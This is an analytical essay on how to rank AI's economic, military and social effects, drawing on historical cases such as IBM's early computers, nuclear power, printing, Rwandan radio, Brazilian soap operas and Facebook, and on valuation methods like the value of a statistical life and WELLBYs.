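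The order changed because IBM began to sell smaller and cheaper machines. Its 701 began as the "Defense Calculator" during the Korean War and rented for $20,000 a month, when the company's other machines rented for about $300. IBM had built 19 by 1954, according to *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's book *Creating the Computer*. It then sold more than a thousand of the 650, announced in 1953, and more than 12,000 of the 1401, released at the end of the decade. The simplest 1401 rented for $2,500 a month. The Computer History Museum's *IBM1401 FactSheet* compares that to the rent for three accounting machines and a calculator, so a firm could replace equipment it already had without spending much more.

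Businesses also needed a lot of help to start using computers. Many wouldn't pay rent on a computer until someone had programmed it for their work, and one witness in the antitrust case recalled that the savings over older methods were marginal at first. Manufacturers therefore included training, software and engineers' time in the price. Revenue figures for 1955 don't measure this effort, which did a lot to bring in the customers of 1963.

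Two managers of the SAGE project at IBM did see the change coming. In a 1954 internal analysis, they predicted that SAGE would contribute directly to commercial computers, save money on research and put IBM ahead of its competitors. They were right. IBM learned from SAGE how to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, which nearly all computers used until the 1970s, and the project led to Sabre, an airline reservation system. *History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, suggests that without some $500 million from SAGE, IBM might not have been able to develop System/360, its most successful family of computers. The company's plans were therefore better evidence of the change than its revenue. In 1953 it was still delivering one 701 a month but was preparing to make several hundred 650s.

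Even plans would have been little use a few years earlier, when IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers. In 1947 a competitor signed a contract to sell one to the insurance company Prudential. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM's furious head, Thomas Watson senior, told his engineers to design something better in a week, but he was so committed to punched cards that nothing came of their design.

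Matthews's example is good evidence that early revenue can be a poor predictor of later revenue. It is weaker evidence that the computer's economic effects overtook its military ones, because a computer's price doesn't measure its effects. Britain's Colossus machines helped to read the German high command's messages in the Second World War but earned no revenue. SAGE cost around $8 billion, and by the time the Air Force had fully deployed it in 1963, the Soviet Union had missiles that SAGE couldn't stop.

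IBM's categories also describe customers rather than effects. The aircraft maker North American used one IBM computer for both payroll and engineering work on a new aircraft. IBM could count a sale like that as business revenue even if the computer helped produce a bomber.

There was no category for social effects. Many writers expected such effects, but not the ones that occurred. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes how the media theorist Marshall McLuhan expected automation to free people for lives of artistic self-creation. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. Unemployment fell from about 5% then to 3.5% by 1969.

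### Nuclear energy

Nuclear energy started in much the same position as the computer. In the early 1950s its main customer was the American military, and enthusiasts expected civilian uses to become far more important. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that his listeners' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission still expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had just over 100 that year.

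France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, but the nuclear share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. The forecasters were right that the fuel would be cheap, but they underestimated the cost of the power stations. That cost rose as construction took longer and regulators asked for more safety equipment, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

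The military effect lasted. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and every confrontation between great powers since 1949 has involved the possibility that both sides would use them. Nobody can say exactly how large this effect is, because much of it consists of wars the weapons may have prevented. Still, few historians would rank nuclear electricity above nuclear weapons. It would have been right to rank the military effect first in August 1945 and to keep it first after hearing Strauss.

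The military was the main early customer for both nuclear fission and computers in the same decade, but military effects remained the largest only for fission. No one could have predicted this difference from 1955 revenue alone. A better clue is how many different things each technology could do. Ding and Dafoe class fission as a narrow technology and the computer as a general-purpose one, which would help explain why businesses found so much more use for computers.

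That test is much easier to apply afterwards. In the 1950s many engineers thought that nuclear energy was general-purpose too. The US Air Force spent about $1 billion trying to develop a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. Ford displayed a model of a car with a small reactor in the back, and government scientists planned to dig harbours with nuclear explosions. A panel of experts in 1955 might well have given fission the higher score for breadth.

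### Printing, cities and the Reformation

The first uses of the printing press would also have been a misleading guide to its effects. Some of the earliest things Johannes Gutenberg printed in Mainz were indulgences, certificates the Catholic Church sold that promised relief from punishment for sins. The Church looked like a natural customer for the press. About sixty years later, Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his attack across Germany.

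Elizabeth Eisenstein and other historians based their arguments about the effects of print mostly on texts and individual lives. Economists have since tried to measure those effects by comparing towns that had a press with similar towns that didn't.

Jeremiah Dittmar published the best-known estimate of printing's economic effect in 2011, in *Information Technology and Economic Change*. He compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with cities that did not. The two groups had grown at similar rates before printing. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew by about 20 percentage points more, while the average city grew by about 30 percent. Economists who had earlier looked for an effect on national output had not found one.

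Printers may have chosen towns that were already about to do well. To address this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz to predict which towns had presses. The first printers learned their craft in Mainz and kept the method of casting metal type secret, so towns close to Mainz tended to get presses sooner. Distance from Mainz should otherwise have little to do with a town's prospects. The estimated effect of printing was larger with this method.

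In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin used the same idea to study religion. He found that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. This very large effect supports historians who think Luther's movement would have struggled without print.

The method is less convincing for religion than for growth. Towns near Mainz were also in or near the German-speaking lands, where Luther's sermons needed no translation and no strong king could suppress them. Rubin controlled for distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, and for several features of local government, but he could not control for everything that makes neighbouring towns alike. Using the same measure of distance for both results raises another problem. If presses made towns Protestant, and Protestant towns then grew faster, part of Dittmar's economic effect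 would have come through religion. That is unlikely, because Davide Cantoni's 2015 study of 272 German cities found that Protestant cities grew no faster than Catholic ones.

Neither estimate gives the total effect of print. A merchant in a town without a press could buy a printed arithmetic book from Venice, which would make his town look more like the towns with presses. Comparing places can't detect an effect that reaches all of them equally.

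### Radio, television and Facebook

Researchers have used the same approach for broadcasting, because hills and distance determine who can receive a signal. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott studied RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. He calculated which villages could receive the station, then compared how many people in each village were later prosecuted for violence in local courts.

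Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. More of the effect on militia violence came from villages next to those with good reception than from those villages themselves, which suggests that listeners recruited people who had not heard the station. These killings count as a military effect in this report because armed groups deliberately used the radio as part of an attack.

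Other researchers doubt that RTLM mattered this much. The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed convicted perpetrators, argued in 2007 that most of them joined in because other men from the area pressed them to in person, not because of anything on the radio. Gordon Danning challenged Yanagizawa-Drott's study in the journal *Civil Wars* in 2018. He argued that a map of where people could have heard a station is not enough to show what the station caused, and that researchers should check such maps against qualitative evidence about the killings. Straus's interviews and the 10% estimate may be compatible, since a man recruited by a neighbour might not know that the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. But hilly villages differ from flat ones in other ways, such as how easily a militia can reach them, and statistical adjustments may not account for all of those differences.

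Television affected fertility in Brazil, which nobody seems to have intended. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), by Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, examined the spread of Rede Globo, the network that dominated Brazilian soap operas. Globo's signal reached different districts in different years from 1965 onwards. Of the leading female characters in its soap operas, 72% had no children and 21% had only one, at a time when Brazilian families were large.

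After Globo's signal reached a district, the chance that a woman there gave birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or around 5% of the average. The effect was stronger among poorer women. Parents in districts with Globo were also more likely to name babies after soap-opera characters, which suggests that people were paying attention to the programmes and not only staying up later.

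Brazilian women had more than six children on average in 1960 and fewer than three by 1991, so a 5% reduction explains only a small part of the change. A 5% reduction from 1.6 children would leave 1.52, which is also a small part of the hypothetical fall to 1.3 used earlier to illustrate what chatbots might do. If Globo is a fair guide, a medium can change family life measurably without transforming a country's population by itself.

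Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's early years in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then admitted other American colleges in groups until it opened to the general public in 2006. The researchers matched the date each college got access with its students' answers to a national health survey, and compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it.

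Access to Facebook worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect other research finds for job loss. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The average effect is small, but it applied to nearly everyone on a campus. The study covers a website with no smartphone app and, for most of the period, no news feed, so we can't use it to judge how harmful today's social media are. It does show that a social effect can arrive before an economic one, because Facebook was earning very little money in those years.

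### How quickly effects arrive and how late researchers find them

| Technology | Effect | When the effect appeared | Year of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Faster growth of cities | Over the century after 1500 | 2011 |
| Printing press | Conversion to Protestantism | From the 1520s | 2014 |
| RTLM radio | More participation in killing | Within a year of the first broadcast | 2014 |
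| Globo television | Fewer births | Within years of the signal's arrival | 2012 |
| Facebook | Worse mental health | Within a few years of launch | 2022 |

These effects arrived at very different speeds, and the differences don't match the division into economic, military and social effects. The quickest was military and the slowest economic, but Facebook's social effect was nearly as quick as RTLM's. The speed seems to depend more on what had to change first. A listener can pick up a machete the same day he hears a broadcast, but a city grows through thousands of decisions to move there, start a business or have children.

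Researchers found all of these effects late. The dates in the last column reflect when economists studied the effects more than when the effects appeared, so they aren't good evidence that social effects are especially slow to appear. The census had recorded Brazil's births long before anyone compared them with Globo's transmitters, and sixteen years passed before the study of Facebook's effect on students. Economic effects can also be found late, as Dittmar's was, after five centuries. Social effects rarely have official statistics of their own, so finding them depends more on someone later thinking of a clever comparison.

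This matters for anyone ranking AI's effects now. Someone ranking Facebook's effects in 2008 would have had the company's financial accounts but no reliable estimate of its effect on students. They could reasonably have treated the social effect as uncertain, but not as zero.

### The cases that nobody tells

A handful of famous technologies can't establish how often early rankings fail. People retell the IBM story because it has a surprising ending, but they rarely tell the story of the shipping container, which made freight cheaper, as its inventors intended. The machine gun and penicillin also did mainly what their first users wanted. In a random sample of a hundred technologies patented in 1950, most might turn out to have had the effects that people expected, or hardly any effects.

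A less selective test comes from a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002, Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true, but about 80% of those on computers and communications had. So informed people could predict quite well what computers would be able to do, though it is easier to predict inventions than to predict which of their consequences will matter most.

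Studies of effects are also a biased sample, because journals prefer to publish papers that find an effect and researchers prefer to study media that they think had one. An exception is Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2008 study of early American television, which reached some cities several years before others. Many people feared that television would make children stupid. They found that an extra year of it before school age raised teenagers' test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. A fair review of past media would include many more cases where a medium had little or no effect.

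The answer can also depend on which precedent a forecaster chooses. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) notes that commentators on AI lean heavily on electrification, whose economic benefits took decades to arrive but were eventually enormous. He thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Information technology raised productivity growth in the 1990s and 2000s, but the boom ended after about ten years. And the great boom after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technology. A forecaster who starts from electrification will expect AI's economic effects to grow for generations, while one who starts from information technology might expect them to be mostly over by 2040.

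Makrehchi's longer list runs from the invention of writing through the Black Death to the internet. He concludes that societies have always absorbed such shocks into new institutions. This is partly a selection effect, since the societies that write general histories are the ones that survived. His list includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. But the Aztec and Inca states were gone within about fifty years, and most of the people they had ruled were dead within little more than a century.

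### Where AI may differ

Krugman also points out that a transformative technology is by definition new, so it is odd to use history to predict its effects. He does it anyway, as does nearly everyone else, because otherwise they would have no evidence. But some differences between AI and earlier technologies bear directly on the lessons above.

AI has spread much faster than early computers did. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT every week, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. At a comparable age, IBM's computers had a few dozen customers. Hundreds of millions of users should be a better sample of what people want from a technology than the air force and some aircraft makers.

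This ranking may still not be stable. The shift towards personal use of ChatGPT that Chatterji and colleagues found took only about a year, so an analyst relying on the earlier figures would already have been quite wrong. Those figures also come from a period when most people used AI by typing questions into a chat window. IBM's ranking changed when the machines became cheap enough for a different kind of customer. AI systems that work for hours without supervision could cause a similar change, because their main buyers may be companies or armies.

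The IBM case doesn't imply that AI's present order will reverse, either. Computers went from military to civilian use, but that doesn't mean AI, which began with businesses and consumers, must go the other way. If early revenue is a poor guide, it gives us little reason to expect the current leader to stay ahead or to fall behind.

AI differs most from nuclear energy in who can get the technology. Makrehchi points out that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas an AI model spreads cheaply once its developer has released it. Governments have kept nuclear weapons to nine countries partly because enriching uranium is difficult. Stopping useful software from spreading would be much harder, so AI's military effects might involve many more states and armed groups. The most capable models, however, need enormous data centres, which makes them more like nuclear technology, at least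 until cheaper models catch up.

Unlike the printing press and the television, AI also carries out tasks and makes choices without a person deciding each step. Every precedent here is a tool whose effects depended on what people did with it. If AI systems come to act largely on their own, the history of tools will be less informative, and nobody can know in advance by how much.

Researchers can measure AI's effects on individuals sooner than they could measure Facebook's, but its effects on whole societies are harder to detect than those of earlier media. Fang and colleagues published a randomised trial of ChatGPT and loneliness in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. But the best studies of print, broadcasting and Facebook all depended on the technology reaching some places before others, and OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day. If ChatGPT changes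 how a whole generation makes friends, there may be no similar group of young people without chatbots to compare them with.

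## How the choice of measure changes the order

Even if researchers could measure AI's effect on friendship as accurately as its effect on output, they would still have to decide how many lost friendships outweigh a 1% rise in GDP. Two attempts to measure change over thousands of years, neither of them about AI, show how much a ranking can depend on such choices.

### Morris's index of social development

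In *Social Development* (2010), the historian Ian Morris estimates when the West overtook the East by scoring the most advanced parts of both regions from 14,000 BC to AD 2000. His index measures a society's ability to get things done, and he stresses that a higher score doesn't mean people are happier.

The index has four parts. Energy capture is the food, fuel and raw materials that each person uses in a day. Organisation is the size of the largest city. War-making capacity is the destructive power available to a society. Information technology covers both how many people can read, write and calculate and the tools they have for doing so. On each part, the region with the higher score in 2000 gets 250 points, and Morris sets the other scores in proportion.

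| Western scores | 1900 | 2000 | Points gained | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 100.25 | 250 | 149.75 | 2.5 |
| Organisation | 61.80 | 156.37 | 94.57 | 2.5 |
| War-making capacity | 5 | 250 | 245 | 50 |
| Information technology | 3.19 | 250 | 246.81 | 78 |

Energy capture is the closest of the four to an economic measure. Whether it changed more than war-making capacity depends on the century, the region and whether growth is counted in points or as a multiple. In the twentieth century, war-making capacity rose fiftyfold while energy capture rose only a little, which could be used to argue that military change outweighed economic change. Between 1800 and 1900, Western energy capture gained 59 points and war-making capacity only 4.5, although war-making capacity grew tenfold and energy capture less than two and a half times. In the East, war-making capacity gained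 fewer points in the twentieth century than any other part of the index.

The fiftyfold figure is also very uncertain. Morris could compare rifles, guns and ships one by one, but he had no formula for combining them, and he calls his ratio "no more than a guesstimate". He thinks a hundredfold rise is about as plausible, and using it would have made war-making the fastest-growing part of the index, ahead of information technology. The choice matters a lot to anyone who uses the parts to rank kinds of change, though it hardly matters for Morris's own purpose, because the war-making scores before 2000 are so small that halving them barely changes a region's total.

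The information technology scores also depend on a judgement. Morris gives Japan 0.3 points in 1900 and 189 in 2000, a 630-fold rise. The score for basic skills rises from 30 to 100, and the rest of the increase comes from a multiplier for electronic media, which he raised from 0.01 to 1.89.

There is also no historical reason to give each part the same maximum of 250 points. The economic historian Eric Jones observes that energy capture is the largest part of the combined index. That is true for nearly all of the period, but energy's share of the West's score fell from 82% in 1800 to 28% in 2000.

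### Muehlhauser's comparison

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for measures of wellbeing and power that go back to 1000 BC. He chose life expectancy, GDP per head, extreme poverty, energy capture, the share of people living in democracies, and Morris's scores for war-making capacity. All six improve sharply soon after 1800. In 1990 prices, world GDP per head stayed between about $90 and $200 a year until then, and had reached $6,539 by 2000. Life expectancy had probably varied by about five years before the Industrial Revolution, and it then rose by about 36 years.

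Muehlhauser counts the power to destroy as a gain in wellbeing because he uses it as a sign of general technological ability. A country that can fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly passengers and goods. So the fiftyfold rise that looks like a huge military effect in Morris's table becomes part of Muehlhauser's evidence that industry made people better off.

War-making capacity is also a poor guide to how deadly wars are. Muehlhauser estimates that Genghis Khan's conquests killed 9.5% of the world's people and the Second World War 2.9%. Morris scores the war-making capacity of the strongest steppe armies at about 0.1 points and that of the West by 1900 at 5. Capacity had therefore grown at least fiftyfold, while the share of people killed was less than a third as large. If AI made armies fifty times as destructive, we couldn't tell from that alone whether more people would die.

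Muehlhauser judges an event's importance by whether it changes long-run trends, and by that test no war in recorded history comes close to the Industrial Revolution. The Second World War is a small kink in the graph of world population. He would start to worry seriously about a lasting reversal if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity, or about 1.1 billion people, within three decades, though he calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary. A war that killed 200 million would fall well short of it. The test is reasonable for studying the path of civilisation, but it gives almost no weight to the deaths themselves.

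Muehlhauser had to leave out social effects because he found no measures of how people felt about their lives, or of trust, relationships and support, that went back far enough. His comparison therefore can't show that industrialisation changed social life less than it changed incomes. The flat lines before 1800 are also not always based on yearly data. For life expectancy, he drew a gently rising line to represent what historians seem to believe. Cold Takes, a blog that discusses the same history, guesses that life got noticeably worse when people took up farming, and says we know very little about the quality of life in most of the period before industry.

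Even the break after 1800 depends partly on how one draws the graph. On an ordinary scale, early growth looks flat because later incomes are so much larger. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the size of the world economy against the time it took to double, on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The Industrial Revolution then looks almost perfectly on trend, because larger economies had been doubling faster for a long time. This analysis, which AI Impacts calls "very crude", weakens the claim that nothing before 1800 pointed towards the rise in incomes, though it doesn't make that rise any smaller.

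### Output, deaths and life satisfaction in dollars

Governments put prices on some things that aren't sold in markets, because they have to decide whether a safer road or a quieter airport is worth the cost. Two of these prices allow a rough comparison of economic, military and social effects.

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a 2025 base year.

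A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to the background paper, *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the bottom of the range is close to the British government's existing value for a year of good health, and the top comes from academic estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

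Suppose that each year AI makes world output 1% larger than it would otherwise be, adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that kills 10 million people, and lowers the life satisfaction of a billion people by 0.1 points. These quantities are invented. The calculation also assumes that world output is $120 trillion and that a pound is worth $1.30.

| Effect | Calculation | Value per year |
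|---|---|---|
| Economic | 1% of $120 trillion | $1.2 trillion gained |
| Military | 1% of 10 million deaths = 100,000, at $14.2 million each | $1.42 trillion lost |
| Social | 0.1 points × 1 billion people = 100 million WELLBYs, at £13,000 each | £1.3 trillion, or $1.69 trillion, lost |

The social effect comes first by size and the economic effect last. An analyst who forgot to convert pounds into dollars would have put the military effect first. HM Treasury also tells analysts to adjust the £13,000 for inflation to the year they are studying, which would increase the social effect's lead.

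Putting a dollar value on each death is hardest to defend when so many people die. We can learn something about how much a driver would give up to reduce a small risk from what she pays for a better airbag, but we can't infer what humanity would give up to prevent a war. At $14.2 million each, 10 million deaths come to $142 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The table also leaves out the war's wounded, refugees and destroyed cities.

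### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table shows the original example with one change. Values are in trillions of dollars a year.

| Change | Economic | Military | Social | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.69 | Social |
| Added war risk is 2 points | 1.20 | 2.84 | 1.69 | Military |
| Added war risk is 0.5 points | 1.20 | 0.71 | 1.69 | Social |
| Loss of life satisfaction is 0.05 points | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.85 | Military |
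| Value of a life follows world income | 1.20 | 0.24 | 1.69 | Social |
| Values of a life and a WELLBY both follow world income | 1.20 | 0.24 | about 0.4 | Economic |
| All the extra output goes to people on a third of average income | 3.60 | 1.42 | 1.69 | Economic |

The military effect moves from last place to first as the added risk of war rises from about 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. Nobody can estimate AI's contribution to the risk of war that precisely.

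The social effect is nearly as sensitive, falling to last place if the loss of life satisfaction is below about 0.07 points. That is a small change to look for in a survey, equivalent to seven people in a hundred rating their life satisfaction one point lower. How long the loss lasts also matters, because people often adapt to changes in their lives. HM Treasury tells analysts to halve the value of an effect that lasts only six months, so if people got used to AI companions within that time, the loss would be $0.85 trillion and would occur once instead of every year.

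Choosing a different value for a WELLBY within the official range can change the order, even without new evidence about AI. At £10,000 per WELLBY, the loss comes to $1.3 trillion, which puts it behind the military effect. HM Treasury also assumes that a drop in life satisfaction from 8 to 7 matters as much as a drop from 4 to 3, and that a point is worth the same for everyone. If AI mostly affected people who were already lonely, many readers would want to give their losses more weight.

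Applying an American price to deaths worldwide makes the military effect look larger. American income per head is about six times the world average, and poorer people can't pay as much to avoid a risk. If the value of a life falls in proportion to income, it is about $2.4 million, and the military effect drops to $0.24 trillion. But the dollar value of a WELLBY also comes from a rich country. Scaling down both values puts the economic effect first, because output is already measured in world prices.

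This adjustment would make sense for deciding how much a poor country should spend on road safety, since its government has less money for everything. It is much harder to accept as a measure of how bad a war is, because a war that killed 10 million Ethiopians would count for a small fraction of one that killed 10 million Americans. The official value of a statistical life has also changed greatly within one country. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) gives the department's first figure, from 1993, as $2.5 million. Inflation explains only part of the rise since then.

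Money has a similar problem, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has few of them. Muehlhauser compares a $500 gift to someone who lives on $730 a year with the same gift to someone on $50,000. Under a common rule, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to income, the gift is worth about 68 times as much to the poorer person. The last row of the table uses this rule, so the rank of AI's economic effects there depends on who gets the money as well as on how much there is. If the extra output went instead to people on four times the average income, it would be worth only $0.3 trillion and the economic effect would come last.

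### The exchange rate in the Delphi survey

A survey can contain an exchange rate of this kind even if nobody intended one. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a death counts the same as $100,000. The American government's figure is 142 times as high, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 7,000 deaths.

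The lower levels of the scale imply different dollar values per casualty. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, so a casualty counted the same as about $1 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Two experts could therefore have imagined the same event and put it at different levels if one judged it by money and the other by deaths.

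As a result, a cyberattack that cost $110 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, while a war that killed 900,000 people and cost $9 billion would not. This tends to rank risks higher if their harm is mostly financial. It is hard to say how a consistent scale would affect the military lead, because the study put weapons and cyberattacks in one category, and a cyberattack could easily reach the financial threshold without any fighting.

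The scale also has no level above catastrophe, so a war that killed 2 million people and one that killed 2 billion would both score 5. The expected-value case for military effects depends on the possibility of a war as deadly as the second, and the average severity scores can't reflect that.

Saeri and colleagues adapted existing scales to compare 24 very different risks, and they acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. For example, they put lasting authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, but suggest it might be closer to a hundred million. They also warn that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe.

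The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI disasters had the opposite bias. It set the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which implies that one death is as bad as $2 billion in damage. A plane crash would meet that threshold much more easily than a financial crisis would. So neither survey's probabilities are much help in judging whether AI will do more harm by killing people or by costing them money.

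### Likely outcomes and longer horizons

In the worked example, the median number of extra war deaths in any year is zero, but the expected number is 100,000. A ranking by median outcomes would therefore put the military effect last.

Over a longer period the two methods can agree. If AI adds a 1% chance of war each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one extra war is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. It passes 50% after 69 years, when the median outcome changes from no extra war to at least one. A ranking based on the most likely outcome could therefore place military effects much higher over the period to 2100 than over the period to 2036, even with the same yearly risk.

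A longer horizon changes the economic effect even more if AI raises the rate of growth instead of raising output once. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 10% larger after ten years and about 2.7 times as large after a hundred. In the worked example, a 10% gain would be worth $12 trillion a year, several times either of the other effects. The size of the economic effect therefore depends heavily on whether the 1% gain happens once, as in the example, or every year. The wellbeing loss could also grow if children raised with chatbots were later less close to their own children. The example holds this loss constant because there is no evidence for estimating how fast it would grow.

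Economists usually give effects less weight the later they occur, and the rate they choose matters over a century. HM Treasury discounts changes in wellbeing by 1.5% a year for the first 30 years, compared with the 3.5% it has long used for most other costs and benefits. The higher rate partly reflects an expectation that people will be richer in future and so value an extra pound less, which doesn't apply to a point of life satisfaction. At these rates, a loss of wellbeing 30 years from now keeps about 64% of its value, and a gain in output about 36%. Discounting therefore lowers the economic effect relative to the social one, and over a hundred years it can greatly shrink both.

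### Effects that people refuse to price

Some people would object to the whole exercise because they think certain losses shouldn't have a price. Suppose a man lets a chatbot choose his job, his town and his vote, and is pleased with the results. His life satisfaction might rise from 6 to 7, which would count as a gain of £13,000 a year. But he has stopped running his own life, and someone who cares about autonomy would call that a loss even if he never complained. HM Treasury itself says that the value of having an option one doesn't use is hard to capture with life-satisfaction measures. Much of autonomy consists of such options, for example being able to turn down advice one usually takes.

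Governments don't insist on pricing everything, either. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains that the British government's rules for judging public spending treat value for money as a balanced judgement that no single figure decides. If officials consider something essential to a project's purpose, HM Treasury makes it a condition every option must meet. A country could treat free elections this way and refuse to weigh them against growth.

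The usual reply is that any ranking weighs such things, whether or not anyone writes down a number. HM Treasury gives a hypothetical example of a flood barrier that would cost £1.2 million more with a path for walkers and cyclists. Officials can't put a reliable price on the path's benefits to the roughly 20,000 people who might use it. If they build the path anyway, they have judged that it is worth at least £60 per user. Similarly, a writer who ranks AI's economic effects above lost autonomy has decided that the extra output is worth more, and leaving out the figure makes that decision harder to check.

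This is a good reply to people who want to rank the effects without weighing them, but not to people who refuse to rank them. Refusing is consistent, because a person can think it wrong to trade elections for any amount of growth and still accept that both matter.

For everyone else, HM Treasury suggests asking how much an unpriced effect would have to be worth to change the decision. In the worked example, suppose a billion people lost some control over their own lives. The loss would outweigh the $1.2 trillion gain in output if each of them valued that control at more than $1,200 a year. Readers can disagree about whether it is worth that much, but this question is more specific than whether autonomy matters more than money.

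## What observations would settle the order

People who measure AI's effects in the same unit can still rank them differently because they expect different things to happen. The table lists predictions for each view that could turn out to be false. Thresholds marked † are proposals without a source. Anyone who finds one too strict can change it, but should do so before the results arrive.

| View | By about 2030 | By about 2040 | Where to look | What would count against it |
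|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic first | US total factor productivity grows by at least 1.5% a year† | At least 2% a year†, or labour-force participation 2 points† below projections based on ageing | Growth accounts, labour surveys | Productivity growth of 1.1% or less†, and participation within 1 point† of projections, to 2040 |
| Military first | Units with AI do at least twice as well† in trials as units that cost the same without it | States behind in AI back down in disputes 10 points† more often than their wealth and forces predict, or AI forces a nuclear power to hide its weapons differently | Military trials, records of disputes, nuclear deployments | Countermeasures cancel most of the gain, and neither disputes nor nuclear deployments change by 2040 |
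| Social first | Trials of a year or more find a change of 0.1 standard deviations† in loneliness or time with friends | People who grew up with chatbots spend 15% more or less† time with others than earlier trends imply | Long trials, time-use and cohort surveys | Large trials rule out effects above 0.05 standard deviations†, and trends don't bend by 2040 |
| Not separable | Trust and voting change most where AI cuts jobs | Effects that need two kinds of change at once make up over half† of the total | Local job figures matched with polls and votes | The same kind of effect ranks first whichever heading gets the shared part |

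The 1.5% productivity threshold lies between the 1.2% that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for 2030 and the 2.0% they expected if AI progress is rapid. The 1.1% threshold matches the Congressional Budget Office's projection for the late 2040s.

A failed prediction is more useful for ranking the effects than a successful one. If AI doubled productivity growth and also made every submarine detectable, the economic and military predictions would both come true, and the order would still depend on how we weigh output against security. Each test also needs a way to separate AI's contribution to a change from other causes in the same years.

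### Growth accounts and early adopters

Growth accounting splits a country's economic growth into the contributions of its inputs and a remainder, called total factor productivity. Each input's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its share of income. If AI systems earned 2% of national income and the stock of them grew by 30% a year, they would contribute 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. That would be three times the contribution of all software in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026), which is 0.20 points a year, and close to that of total factor productivity, which is 0.65.

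Nobody can yet do this sum properly for AI. National accounts mix AI with other computers, software and research, and the big technology companies don't report it separately, according to Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. A new international standard should help. According to Strassner, in *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, it gives AI its own line under computer software, and the UN Statistics Division wants countries to adopt the standard in 2029–2030. But the new line will record the AI systems that firms build for themselves at cost, which may be far from their value.

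Investment figures measure building and buying, not how much more people produce with AI, so a construction boom is easy to mistake for a productivity boom. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025, but much of the equipment came from abroad. Axios reports a Federal Reserve estimate that AI spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in late 2025 before subtracting imports, and only 0.14 points afterwards.

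To measure AI's effect on firms, economists compare those that adopt it early with those that adopt it late. In *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) group firms by the year they adopted AI and follow each group from five years before adoption to five years after, comparing it with firms that haven't adopted AI yet. They also assign made-up adoption dates to firms that never used AI. If the method finds an "effect" in those firms, it is measuring something other than AI.

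AI's effect on firms is hard to isolate because adopters were different to begin with. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that adopters in Europe are larger and more innovative and invest more per employee. To account for this, they matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the Americans' adoption rate as a stand-in for its own. They estimate that AI raises output per worker by 4%, with no loss of jobs. I see no reason in the design to dismiss this estimate, but a boom in one industry on both continents could raise both adoption and productivity, and their survey counts big-data analytics as AI.

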